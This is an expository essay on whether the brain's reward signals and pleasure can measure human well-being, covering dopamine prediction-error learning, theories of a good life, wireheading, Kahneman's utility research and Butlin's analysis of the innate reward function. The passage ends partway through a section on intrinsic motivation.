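# Whether the brain's reward signals can measure human good, and how drugs and stimulation distort them

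## Reward signals, pleasure and theories of a good life

The reward system is a set of connected brain structures that become active when a person gets, expects or pursues something rewarding, such as a meal or a pay rise. It drives learning, motivates people to pursue things they have learned to expect, and plays a part in pleasure. Neuroscientists can record its activity, and if that activity rises when good things happen to people, it might show how well a person's life is going. Whether it can do so depends partly on facts about the brain and partly on what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, which philosophers have argued about since Plato.

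### Four things called reward

Scientists and everyone else use the word "reward" for several things at once. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* attributes some of the field's past confusion to this, and splits reward into pleasure, learning and motivation. A different split is more useful for questions about well-being. Suppose a thirsty walker comes to a stream and drinks.

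In one sense, a reward is an event, such as a drink. The neurophysiologist Schultz (2015) points out in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* that no physical property distinguishes such events. The body has receptors for light and taste but none for reward. Scientists therefore define a reward by behaviour, as anything that makes an individual come back for more. This definition includes food, water and sex, but also money, jokes and the wheel a mouse runs on without being given anything for it.

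The reward function is the rule that gives a drink a positive score and a twisted ankle a negative one. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. The reward function leaves out beliefs about how the world works, which *On the origin of the reward function* assigns to a separate "transition function". The transition function covers the belief that opening the fridge will probably lead to a chocolate bar, while the reward function determines how much the chocolate is worth. In people the reward function is largely innate. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, describes it as an innate disposition to treat stimuli as having values for the purpose of learning. In his examples, food, sex and some social interactions score positively, and injury and illness score negatively. Ice-cream, books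 and particular friendships are not on the list because people have to learn to value them, so two people with the same reward function could still end up with very different tastes.

The reward signal is the activity in the walker's brain that registers how rewarding the drink is and drives learning from it. Researchers can measure it by counting the electrical pulses of single neurons, tracking the concentration of chemical messengers, or using a scanner to follow changes in blood oxygen. The scanner is the only method that doesn't require surgery, but it is also the least direct.

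The pleasure that the walker feels comes last. It usually accompanies reward, but not always. Schultz doubts that a monkey who receives hundreds of 0.1-millilitre drops of water in a morning feels a rush of pleasure at every one. Hungry people eat meals they don't enjoy, and parents get up for a crying baby at three in the morning, though few would say they enjoy it.

Philosophers disagree about what pleasure is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) recounts how Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, looked for a single feeling common to everything he enjoyed and did not find one. Gilbert Ryle later denied that pleasure is an episode of experience, and Fred Feldman considers it an attitude that need not involve feeling. *Pleasure* cautions that Sidgwick's failure does not show that no such feeling exists, because people are poor at inspecting their feelings and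 attending to a pleasure may itself dampen it. Anyone who hopes to identify pleasure in a brain scan still has to decide what they mean by pleasure.

### The main circuit

Much of the research concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger. The most relevant dopamine cells lie in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain near the top of the brainstem. Their fibres run forward to parts of the cortex and to the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the front half of the brain. *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* describes a loop that runs from the accumbens through the neighbouring ventral pallidum to the thalamus, then to the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead and back to the accumbens. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, the cortical coding of pleasure in humans may peak in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal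 cortex just above the eye sockets.

Two processes share this circuit. Liking is the pleasure taken in something while one has it. Wanting, also called incentive salience, is the pull towards something or its cues, and it can occur without liking. The large dopamine system drives wanting, while liking depends on a much smaller and more fragile set of sites. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* offers this difference as one possible reason why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

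Researchers call these sites hedonic hotspots. They found the hotspots by injecting tiny amounts of a drug into an animal's brain, or by switching cells on and off with light, and then watching the animal's face as it tasted sugar. Rats and human babies make similar faces when they taste something pleasant. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists hotspots in one quarter of the accumbens's inner shell, in half of the ventral pallidum, and in patches of the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain.

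*Can they Feel?* distinguishes brain activity that causes pleasure from activity that only correlates with it. The ventral pallidum is the strongest candidate for a cause. In rodents, it is the only hotspot whose destruction eliminates normal pleasure in sensations, whereas damage to the accumbens may reduce that pleasure only slightly. A measure of pleasure could still use activity that doesn't cause it, as long as the two remained correlated.

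### The learning rule

Reward changes what an animal expects, and a short piece of arithmetic describes how. A learned value is the reward that the learner has come to expect from a situation or an action. The prediction error is the gap between that expectation and what arrives:

prediction error = reward − learned value

new learned value = old learned value + learning rate × prediction error

The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience shifts the expectation. Suppose a bell rings before every sip of juice, and each sip is worth 10 in some arbitrary unit. The bell starts with a learned value of 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

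| Sip | Reward | Learned value before | Prediction error | Learned value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 9.375 |

The error halves each time, so the learned value approaches 10 and equals 10 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) after *n* sips. With a learning rate of 0.1, learning is much slower, and the first four errors are 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. Errors can also be negative. With the original rate of 0.5, if the bell rings a fifth time and no juice comes, the error is −9.375, and the bell's learned value drops by half to about 4.69.

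Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed the best-known early version of this rule in 1972. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how their model multiplies the prediction error by terms for how noticeable the cue and the outcome are, which serve as the learning rate. The model explained an odd result that Leon Kamin had found in rats. Once a rat has fully learned that a bell predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a light added alongside the bell, because the food is no longer a surprise and the error is zero.

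The Rescorla–Wagner model treats each trial as a single lump of time. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to run from moment to moment, under the name of temporal difference learning. Their prediction error adds the value of the situation that comes next, discounted for delay:

prediction error = reward + (discount × value of the next situation) − value of the present situation

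This lets value pass from one cue to an earlier cue that predicts it. A click that reliably comes before the bell, for example, can gain value of its own because it leads to a situation the learner already expects to be good.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many midbrain dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like the error term. The cells fired more at an unexpected reward, did not change their firing at a fully expected one, and fell quiet when an expected reward did not come. Dudhabhate and Costa count this among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they also describe an active dispute over how much of dopamine's function it explains.

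This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure well-being. The juice in the table is worth 10 in every row, but the prediction error shrinks, so a measure based on the error would rate the fourth sip at an eighth of the first. Someone whose life was reliably full of good things, and who had come to expect them, might score close to zero.

### Three theories of a good life

In philosophy, well-being means what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to good as a means to something else. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses the standard example of a mere means, wealth. Well-being also differs from moral goodness, since giving money away may be admirable whether or not it makes the giver's own life better.

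The usual classification of theories of a good life comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader one. Hedonism holds that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only displeasure is bad. Desire theory, also called the preference-satisfaction account, holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Objective list theory holds that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them.

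A thought experiment by Robert Nozick shows how hedonism, desire theory and objective list theory differ. In it, a machine can give anyone any experience, so convincingly that the user believes it is real. A woman who wants above all to write a fine novel spends her life attached to the machine. She feels the struggle with the draft and the joy of finishing, but no novel exists. For a hedonist, her life goes exactly as well as that of a real novelist with the same feelings. A desire theorist disagrees, because the woman wanted to write a novel and never did. An objective list theorist can add that the woman lacks real achievement and is badly mistaken about her own life.

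If she had instead only ever wanted the experience of writing, she would have got what she wanted, so the desire theorist would no longer have a complaint, but the objective list theorist still would.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* stresses that theories of well-being answer two easily confused questions: which things are good for a person, and what makes them good. A hedonist and a desire theorist could agree that only pleasant experiences benefit anyone, but disagree about why. The hedonist would say these experiences are good because they are pleasant, and the desire theorist would say they are good because people want them. The two theories are even harder to tell apart if pleasure is simply any experience that a person wants to continue.

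Wanting, as neuroscientists use the term, does not correspond to desire theory in the way that liking might correspond to hedonism. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who developed the distinction between liking and wanting, separate this kind of wanting, called incentive salience, from ordinary desire. An ordinary desire has a content that a person can state, such as finishing a degree, while incentive salience is an urge that cues set off. A smoker may sincerely want to quit and still feel a strong pull at the sight of a lighter. Desire theorists mostly mean ordinary desire, which a reading of the dopamine system could miss entirely. Objective list theory has no obvious counterpart in the brain, since whether a friend is loyal or a belief is true depends on the world outside the brain.

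### Wireheading and hijacking

Wireheading means producing reward by acting directly on the system that registers it, which in people means stimulating the brain. The word comes from Larry Niven's science fiction. In his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* and related stories, a wirehead is someone with an implant that feeds current to the brain's pleasure centre, and most wireheads die because they stop looking after themselves. Niven was thinking of real experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

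Hijacking, the broader term, means activating the reward system without the events it evolved to register. An electrode does this, and so does an addictive drug that makes dopamine cells release dopamine in the absence of food, sex or company.

These cases require a choice between the four senses of reward, because a life can be full of reward in one sense and not in another. If the thirsty walker gets an electrode instead of the stream, the rewarding event is missing and the walker stays dehydrated, but the signal may be stronger than any drink could produce. Whether the walker feels pleasure depends on which cells the current reaches. The learning rule still applies, so if the current adds 10 to the reward term, the learned value of pressing the button rises just as the bell's did.

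### Constituting a good and indicating it

Much of the argument about reward and well-being confuses two claims. The first is that reward constitutes a person's good, so that a good life is simply one with plenty of reward, in whichever of the four senses. The second is that reward indicates a person's good, because the things that benefit people tend to produce it. If reward is only an indicator, measuring it still gives information about how people are doing, but raising it directly need not make them better off, just as pushing a fuel gauge to "full" adds no petrol to the tank.

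Wireheading poses a different problem for each claim. If the reward signal constitutes the good, then a wirehead with a strong enough signal has a superb life, and anyone who finds that absurd has to reject the claim. If the signal only indicates the good, the wirehead's signal is a false reading, and the claim can still hold for people without electrodes. But a defender of this weaker claim needs a separate account of what is good for people, and some way to check the signal against it.

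In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) makes a closely related distinction in the theory of motivation. He argues that reward signals are evidence about "basic value", his term for the quantity that a mind tries to obtain. He compares this to sight, where the pattern on the retina is evidence of how far away a tree is, but the resulting perception is about the tree and not the retina. Reward that someone manufactures on purpose is then like an optical illusion, which a person can discount once they know its source. He adds that the signal can be noisy but must be right on average for learning to work. If basic value lay in healthy eating and the signal followed sugar, the learner would never arrive at the right values, however long it kept learning.

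Even so, basic value is not the same as well-being. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in steering motivation. He uses an imaginary man called Kurt, whose mind aims at holiness, to show that the target need not exist. A signal could be excellent evidence of what Kurt's mind aims at without being any evidence of what would be good for him.

Someone can also accept both the constituting claim and the indicating claim, but about different things. A hedonist may hold that pleasure constitutes the good and that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex only indicates pleasure. An objective list theorist who thinks that neither pleasure nor reward is the whole of the good can still accept a reward signal as a rough sign that someone has friends and enough to eat.

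There are four competing views of how reward relates to a good life. The first is that pleasure is the good and brain activity can measure it. The second is that the innate reward function is the standard, so a good life is one that scores high on it. The third, the desire view, is that a good life is one in which people get what they want, regardless of what their brains register. The fourth is that a good life needs more than pleasure or reward. Defenders of these views disagree about whether reward signals track pleasure, wanting or learning, and about what electrodes in the brains of animals and patients really produced. They also disagree about how addictive drugs distort reward learning, and about whether any measure of reward stays informative once someone tries to maximise it.

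## The view that pleasure is the good and brain activity can measure it

The first of the four views combines an ethical claim, hedonism, with the scientific claim that pleasure happens in the brain, where a good enough instrument could measure it. If both are true, an outsider could find out how well someone's day went even if that person forgot, misjudged or lied about it.

### Bentham's sums and Edgeworth's machine

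Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wanted legislators to treat pleasure as a quantity. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he lists seven things that affect the value of a pleasure or a pain: intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, fecundity (the chance that more of the same will follow), purity (the chance that the opposite will not follow) and extent (the number of people affected). To judge an act, an official would add up the pleasures it brings one person, subtract the pains, repeat this for everyone else affected, and add up the results. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every decision, but saw it as a standard that quicker judgements could approach more or less closely.

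Of Bentham's seven measures of pleasure, a brain recording could supply only intensity and duration, but a hedonist needs little else from it. Certainty and nearness matter to someone who is still planning, and extent is the number of people affected, which can be counted without a recording. Bentham says that fecundity and purity, which concern the pleasures and pains that follow, strictly belong to the act and not to the pleasure, and a long enough recording would pick up those later feelings anyway.

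The economist Francis Edgeworth imagined the missing instrument. Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), called it a hedonimeter, a machine that continually registers the height of a person's pleasure. Its needle would flicker with the passions, hold steady during intellectual work and sink close to zero for hours at a time. If the needle traced a curve on a moving sheet, the happiness between two moments would be the area between the curve and the zero line:

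happiness from time *a* to time *b* = ∫ₐᵇ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is the height of pleasure at time *t*, so an hour at height 4 adds as much as two hours at height 2. According to Colander (2007), in *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility*, Edgeworth argued that utility was directly measurable and looked to new work in "physio-psychology" to measure it.

To measure pleasure as an area, Edgeworth needed a unit of height, or intensity. He used the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice and counted all such increases as equal. He argued that if someone preferred one of these increases to another, the preferred one must be more pleasant, since only pleasure is at stake. But it would then contain at least two noticeable steps, so it would not be the smallest increase. He admitted that this was no proof. He also worried that an hour by the clock might hold more feeling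 in one state of mind than in another. He thought that feeling in dreams was fast but faint.

### Four kinds of utility

During the twentieth century economists stopped using "utility" for pleasure and used it for the weight that an outcome has in people's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argued for bringing the older meaning back alongside the newer one. They distinguish:

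- experienced utility, or how good an outcome feels while a person lives through it
- decision utility, or the weight the outcome has in choice
- remembered utility, or how good it seems in retrospect
- predicted utility, or how good the person expects it to feel.

Their example of how decision utility and experienced utility can differ is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The left one shocks him painfully whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he expects nothing bad from either toaster and is indifferent between them. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, although their experienced utilities are very different.

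The list is slightly untidy, because Kahneman and colleagues treat remembered utility as one form of experienced utility. They call the other form "instant utility", the pleasure or distress of the moment. A hedonist needs to measure instant utility from brain activity, because adding it up over time gives the total. A signal that tracked decision utility would be the same for the two toasters.

People with normal memories also choose things that feel worse. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and other colleagues, 32 volunteers twice held a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial added 30 seconds, during which the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which still hurt. The volunteers reported their pain throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, it dropped clearly in the extra 30 seconds, from an average of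 8.5 to 4.4. Offered a choice of which trial to repeat, 17 of those 21 picked the long one.

If these volunteers' pain held steady at 8.5 for the first minute and then fell evenly to 4.4, it averaged 6.45 over the last 30 seconds, which added 193.5 units of pain.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pain × seconds | 8.5 × 60 = 510 | 510 + 6.45 × 30 = 703.5 |
| Average of worst moment and end | 8.5 | (8.5 + 4.4) ÷ 2 = 6.45 |

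The long trial contains about 38% more pain, yet most people preferred it, for the reason shown in the bottom row. Kahneman and colleagues found that people remember an episode roughly by averaging its most intense moment with its end, and give almost no weight to its length. Among colonoscopy patients in Toronto, whose procedures varied widely in length, the correlation between duration and remembered badness was only 0.03. These were all short episodes that people sat through passively, so the rule may not extend to a marriage or a career. The results still show that neither memory nor choice can replace a record of how people felt at each moment.

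Such records exist for ordinary days too. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, describe a study in which 1,018 working women in Texas divided the previous day into episodes and rated how they had felt in each. On a scale from 0 to 6, enjoyment averaged 4.68 when they were socialising with friends, 2.97 when commuting alone and 2.15 when their only activity was interacting with the boss. Income correlated at 0.20 with the women's overall satisfaction with life but at only 0.05 with their enjoyment over the day. A government that based policy on momentary pleasure would therefore give less weight to income than one that used satisfaction surveys.

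### What the sum takes for granted

Kahneman and colleagues did not simply assume that moments add up. They proved that a kind of adding follows from three conditions. Attaching a stretch of neutral experience to an episode must leave its total unchanged. Raising the pleasure of any moment must never lower the total. Replacing one part of an episode with a better part must improve the whole. The three conditions hold if and only if the ranking of episodes matches the ranking of

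∫ v(u(t)) dt

where *v* converts each rating into a value, never falls as the rating rises, and gives 0 for a neutral rating.

The conversion *v* can change which of two pains counts as worse. At face value, 10 minutes of pain at level 8 totals 80 and 25 minutes at level 4 totals 100, so the longer, milder pain is worse. But if the steps near the top of the scale are larger, and the right conversion squares each rating, the totals become 640 and 400, and the shorter, sharper pain is worse. Kahneman and colleagues show that *v* can be omitted only if the ratings already have equal steps.

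Kahneman and Riis defend the third condition against the objection that the order of experiences seems to matter, as when a heavy lunch spoils a game of tennis straight afterwards. They reply that the order matters only because it changes how much the person enjoys the tennis. The ratings will include that change, so their order adds nothing. For this to work, the ratings must capture everything relevant about how a moment feels. *Back to Kahneman* argues that it may be hard to find slices of life that someone can measure this completely, and that are independent enough of the rest of the person's life for the sum to apply.

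The best-developed method for measuring pleasure comes from Kahneman, who did not accept that pleasure is the good and never claimed that the sum was the whole of a good life. The 1997 article applies only where "a separate value judgment" has already made pleasure the relevant test. In their *Preface* to a handbook of hedonic psychology, Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz expected real-time and physiological measures to become the standard for pleasure and pain, but they also wrote that the quality of life is more than a balance of the two. Kahneman, writing with Riis, withdrew his earlier claim that people's overall judgements of their lives are just flawed readings of their moment-by-moment happiness. In 2018 he told an interviewer that the story people can tell about their lives mattered much more to him.

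### The experience requirement

The main argument for that ethical half starts from the claim that nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting their experience. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) calls this the experience requirement. For example, if a man's friends mock him behind his back and he never finds out or feels any effect, it can seem that the mockery does not harm him. Many people do not share this intuition, so Bramble offers them an argument for the requirement.

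Bramble argues that success or fame cannot benefit someone unless it makes a difference to their experience. If it could benefit them without doing so, it could also benefit them after they had died, and nothing can benefit the dead. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson badly wanted people to appreciate their work, and after their deaths a great many people did. Their lives still seem unfortunate, partly because the fame came so late.

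Opponents can dispute either premise. They might say that posthumous fame did improve Van Gogh's life, but not enough to make it fortunate. Bramble concedes this is possible but sees no principled reason why such benefits should always be small. Alternatively, opponents might say that death rules out such benefits because it leaves nobody to receive them. Bramble asks why a person must still be alive to benefit if the benefit doesn't work through anything the person undergoes. That is a fair question, but an opponent might reasonably reply that a friend's loyalty can be good for someone only while that person exists, just as people can be married only while alive, even though being married doesn't depend on what they are experiencing.

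Hedonism also goes further than the experience requirement, since it holds that benefits must change pleasure or displeasure, not just experience. Bramble takes the step from experience to pleasure for granted. But a person might think that understanding a proof, or seeing the sea for the first time, is a valuable experience beyond the pleasure in it. That person could accept the experience requirement and still think that a perfect hedonimeter leaves something out. Lives spent in a simulation or under permanent stimulation raise stronger doubts about the requirement itself.

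The argument also restricts what pleasure can be. If an experience counted as pleasant merely because the person wanted it to continue, a change in wanting could change someone's well-being while everything felt exactly the same, which the requirement forbids. Bramble concludes that hedonists should take pleasure to be a felt quality. A familiar objection is that pleasures have no feeling in common. Bramble answers that people are poor judges of their own feelings, and he borrows a story from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who sincerely looks for anger in himself while washing the dishes and finds none, though his wife can tell from his face that he is angry. This answer helps hedonism as a theory but creates a problem for measurement, because the reports that an instrument has to match may be mistaken.

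### Pleasure as a reward event or a representation

In *Contingent Creatures* (1995), the philosopher Carolyn Morillo set out what she called a reward event theory of motivation and value. The theory connects events in the brain's reward system to the pleasure people feel, what ultimately motivates them, and what has value in itself. It implies that the stream matters to the thirsty walker because drinking from it sets off such an event. Morillo treated the claim that people ultimately pursue only pleasure as an empirical theory, which evidence from the brain could support or undermine.

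If she is right, a recording of reward events measures the good itself, rather than just indicating how well a life is going. But the theory requires that the same event both feels good and motivates. If wanting can occur without liking, and especially if dopamine tracks something other than pleasure, a defender has to say which of the two has value. A hedonist would have to choose liking, and value would then no longer be tied to motivation.

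In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees with Morillo that conscious pleasure has a feel, though a subtle one, but unlike her he holds that it also represents something. In a theory he developed in books published in 2024 and 2025, pleasure represents adaptive value, roughly how much something contributes to survival and reproduction, and displeasure represents the opposite. The brain doesn't need a concept of adaptive value to represent it this way. Pleasure carries information about adaptive value, which explains why pleasure is useful in learning and in decisions. Pleasure can therefore be correct or incorrect, much as a perception of distance can be. When someone considers going for a swim, the brain's valuation networks respond to the imagined swim with some degree of pleasure, which becomes part of the desire to go. Carruthers therefore explains desire by pleasure,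 and rejects the common view that pleasure is just an experience someone wants to continue. He points out that people enjoy finishing an onerous task without wanting the finishing to go on.

Carruthers draws no conclusion about welfare in *Pleasure and Desire*, so the following inferences are not his. If his account is right, a perfect hedonimeter would record the brain's running estimate of adaptive value. A hedonist would count every pleasure in full, even when that estimate is mistaken. Someone who wanted to discount mistaken pleasures would have the awkward task of explaining why adaptive value should be the standard. For example, a couple using contraception may be getting a false reading of the adaptive value of sex, but it would be odd to say that their pleasure therefore does them less good.

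Carruthers also holds that some pleasure is unconscious. His example is the signal that the gut sends to deep parts of the brain when it detects sugar or fat. If the experience requirement is true, pleasure that nobody feels benefits nobody, so a hedonimeter would have to detect both felt and unfelt pleasure and tell them apart. Unfelt pleasure differs from pleasure that a person feels but misses through inattention. Bramble allows that people can feel a pleasure without being aware of it, and would want the hedonimeter to include it.

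### Whether a brain signal can correct a report

Researchers cannot identify pleasure from brain activity alone. They have to learn which activity accompanies it by asking people, or by watching how people and animals behave. It may seem to follow that the signal is not independent evidence of pleasure, and that a person's report must be right whenever the two conflict.

People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold, and later used them to correct those feelings. This suggests that an instrument can be tested where people's reports are reliable and then used where they are not. Researchers could test a brain signal for pleasure against immediate reports from many people, then use it to help check memories of pleasure and comparisons across languages.

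Kahneman and Riis proposed a test of this sort in the mid-2000s. Americans reported much higher life satisfaction than the French, a gap about as large as that between employed and unemployed Americans. Kahneman and Riis suspected that the French just gave gloomier answers in surveys. The French also rated their health much lower, yet lived three years longer. Across 18 wealthy Western countries, average self-rated health had almost no correlation with life expectancy (−0.03) but a strong one with life satisfaction (0.85).

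The proposed check was prefrontal asymmetry, a difference in activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain that scalp electrodes can detect. Earlier research had linked it to the balance of good and bad feelings. Suppose that reported satisfaction rises with the reading in both countries, but that Americans answer one point higher than the French at any given reading, for example 7.5 out of 10 rather than 6.5. Kahneman and Riis would attribute that gap to how people talk about their lives and subtract it.

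That correction is reasonable, but it works only if the same reading indicates the same amount of pleasure in both countries. A critic could say that the French really get less pleasure at a given level of asymmetry, and more asymmetry data would not settle the matter. Background knowledge favours Kahneman and Riis, since ways of speaking obviously differ between countries and nobody has offered a reason why the link between this brain signal and pleasure should differ too. A separate doubt is that the asymmetry also reflects how inclined someone is to approach or avoid things, and a furious person may be very inclined to approach while feeling awful.

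The case for overruling a report is weaker with a single person. If the signal indicates pleasure but the person reports displeasure, the correlation between signals and reports across a population does not show which is wrong in this case, though other evidence might. Kahneman and colleagues note that reports, facial expressions and physiological measures agree only imperfectly, and propose to define instant utility by what they share. If Schwitzgebel's face, pulse and brain all suggested anger, his denial at the sink would be less credible. Even then, the instrument will reproduce any bias shared by all the reports used to calibrate it. If everyone exaggerates their enjoyment in a laboratory, for example, the hedonimeter's readings will be too high.

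### A zero point, equal units and comparison between people

Measuring whether a life contains more pleasure than displeasure requires a scale with a zero point. Kahneman and colleagues compare this neutral point to feeling neither hot nor cold. If a person puts one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. They argue that the neutral feeling is constant even though its causes vary, so it can serve as a fixed point for comparisons, even between people.

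This supports a zero in experience, but finding the same zero in a brain recording is a separate problem. The ordinary firing rate of dopamine cells cannot mark it, because the cells fire at that rate even during a delicious meal if the meal is fully expected. In *Objective Happiness*, Kahneman (1999) accepts that separate systems in the brain seem to handle good and bad and can be active at once. A net reading of zero could then come from a calm afternoon or from a funeral full of laughter and grief. He still considers a single good-or-bad value for each moment useful.

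A small error in where zero is set has large effects, because people spend much of their lives near it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that background mood and small shifts in it matter most, over time, to how a life feels. Suppose an instrument records an average of 0.5 above zero over sixteen waking hours, for a total of +8. If it has set zero one unit too low, the true average is −0.5 and the true total is −8, so the day was mildly unpleasant overall.

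Kahneman and Riis suggest another way to find the sign, by asking whether people want the present moment to continue or end. They acknowledge that the answer depends partly on what is coming next. Carruthers's example of the onerous task is a further difficulty, because the moment of finishing is pleasant even though nobody wants to prolong it.

Equal units are harder to establish than a zero. A cell firing twice as fast does not show that pleasure has doubled, and Edgeworth's smallest noticeable step measures only what people can tell apart. The most promising way to get equal units is to compare durations. If a patient judges 10 minutes at level 8 to be exactly as bad as 25 minutes at level 4, then level 8 is two and a half times as bad. Health economists already reason this way when they ask how many years in perfect health would be worth ten years on dialysis. But these ratios come from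 the patient's judgement, and the scale for the brain recording is derived from them.

Some evidence supports comparing experiences between people. In the colonoscopy research, an observer who watched 53 patients and estimated their discomfort every minute could predict how badly they would later rate the procedure, with a correlation of 0.71. Kahneman and colleagues take this as a sign that people share a common scale. The result does show that observers can tell who is having a worse time on a shared scale of behaviour and words. But it would be the same if one patient felt everything twice as intensely as another and both had learned to call their worst pain a 10. A brain scanner does not remove this problem, because a stronger reading in one person may reflect differences in blood vessels rather than in feeling.

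Edgeworth stipulated that a just noticeable increase in pleasure counts the same in anybody, and he acknowledged that he could not prove this axiom. He argued that utilitarianism does not imply equality, since if some people have a greater capacity for pleasure, giving them more may produce the greatest total. Anyone who wants to use brain readings to share out resources would face the same conclusion, which would depend heavily on an untested assumption about whose signals mean more.

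### Objections from economics

Economists traditionally left pleasure out of their theories because they believed that nobody could observe it and that nobody needed to, since rational people's choices would already reveal what felt best to them. The cold-water experiment undermines the second reason, and critics of neural utility now rely on other arguments.

The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli, in *The Futile Search for True Utility* (2013), objects that the debate uses the word "utility" for several notions. In standard economic theory, utility is a mathematical way of representing preferences, so discovering a quantity that neurons compute would not show that economists had been looking for it. He also doubts that economists should rebuild their theory of decisions on such a quantity. A hedonist can grant nearly all of this. Fumagalli criticises the use of neural utility to analyse decisions,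 whereas the hedonist wants to know how people feel, whichever quantity economists call utility.

The economist Douglas Bernheim poses a more direct challenge. He and Antonio Rangel developed a form of welfare economics that judges welfare by people's choices, even when those choices are inconsistent. Brain data plays a smaller role in this approach. It helps identify choices that people made without properly noticing or remembering their options, so that economists can set those choices aside. This approach could deal with the cold-water trials without measuring pain. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always chose the short one. An economist could keep that choice, discard the one that rested on a distorted memory, and agree with the hedonist about which trial was worse.

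The hedonist can reply that some people, such as newborn babies and patients with severe brain injuries, cannot compare two treatments and make the better-informed choice. A pleasure signal might still show which treatment is better for them. But these patients cannot report how they feel either, so doctors would have to rely on a signal calibrated on other people's brains.

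## The view that a good life scores high on a person's innate reward function

Anyone who knew a person's innate reward function could measure how well that person's week went by adding up the scores the function gives to the week's meals, injuries and evenings in company. They could take these events from a diary, without recording the person's brain. Brain research would help to discover which events the function scores, and how highly.

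Butlin examined this idea in 2021 because he wanted to know what AI systems should promote if engineers build them to learn what people value and then try to bring it about. People value things through their choices, their desires, their opinions about what is worth having, the learned values their brains compute, and their innate reward functions. Butlin asks which of these an AI system should go by. He assesses the reward function as one candidate and does not endorse it.

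The main attraction of this view is that people learn their other values from their innate reward function, which Butlin therefore calls a description of a person's most fundamental values. What people learn also depends on their circumstances, so a man whose parents praised him only for good marks may grow up to prefer overtime to friends. A measure based on his choices would rate his eighty-hour weeks highly. But if his reward function gives time with friends a high score, a measure based on that function would show that he is missing something.

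### Butlin's test

Butlin holds that a set of values makes a good target only if a life that scored highly by those values would be good for the person living it. Applying this condition requires some prior idea of what is good for people, which philosophers dispute. As a rough check, Butlin therefore uses the goods that objective list theorists usually name, as summarized by the philosopher Guy Fletcher. He is also wary of any standard that gives a high score to a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation.

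The condition requires high-scoring lives to be good, but it allows good lives to score low. A nun who fasts and keeps silence for weeks might have an excellent life and a very low score. This may not matter much to an engineer who only wants to avoid promoting something bad, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to measure how people are doing, because they could mistake the nun's low score for misery.

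Butlin describes a high-scoring life as one with plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. He includes good relationships because he assumes that high levels of social reward require real friends and family. This is a big assumption, because he also says that people have to learn to value particular friendships and that only "some social interactions" are innately rewarding. If the function rewards smiles and attentive faces, a rich man surrounded by flatterers could score as high as a man with friends.

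| Good | Would a high-scoring life include it? |
|---|---|
| Pleasure | Depends on how pleasure is related to reward |
| Happiness | Probably, if the life is good in other ways |
| Aesthetic experience | Unclear |
| Friendship | Yes, if high social reward requires real friends |
| Virtue | Not necessarily |
| Knowledge, achievement, developed abilities, rational activity, excellence in work and play | Only if learning and mastery are rewarding in themselves |

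Butlin thinks the goods in the last row are the most likely to be missing. Virtue looks at least as likely to be missing, since a successful fraudster can be well fed, popular and free from injury. Happiness is also less certain than Butlin presumes, because some people with enough to eat and loving families are depressed.

### Learning as a reward

Butlin answers the worry about knowledge and achievement by saying that people seem to find learning rewarding in itself. Much of the evidence comes from animal studies, which Barto (2012) reviews in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. Under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. In 1950 Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical puzzle,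 and over many hours the monkeys learned to unlatch it without mistakes, even though they got no food for it. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan grouped such findings under the term "intrinsic motivation", which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable.

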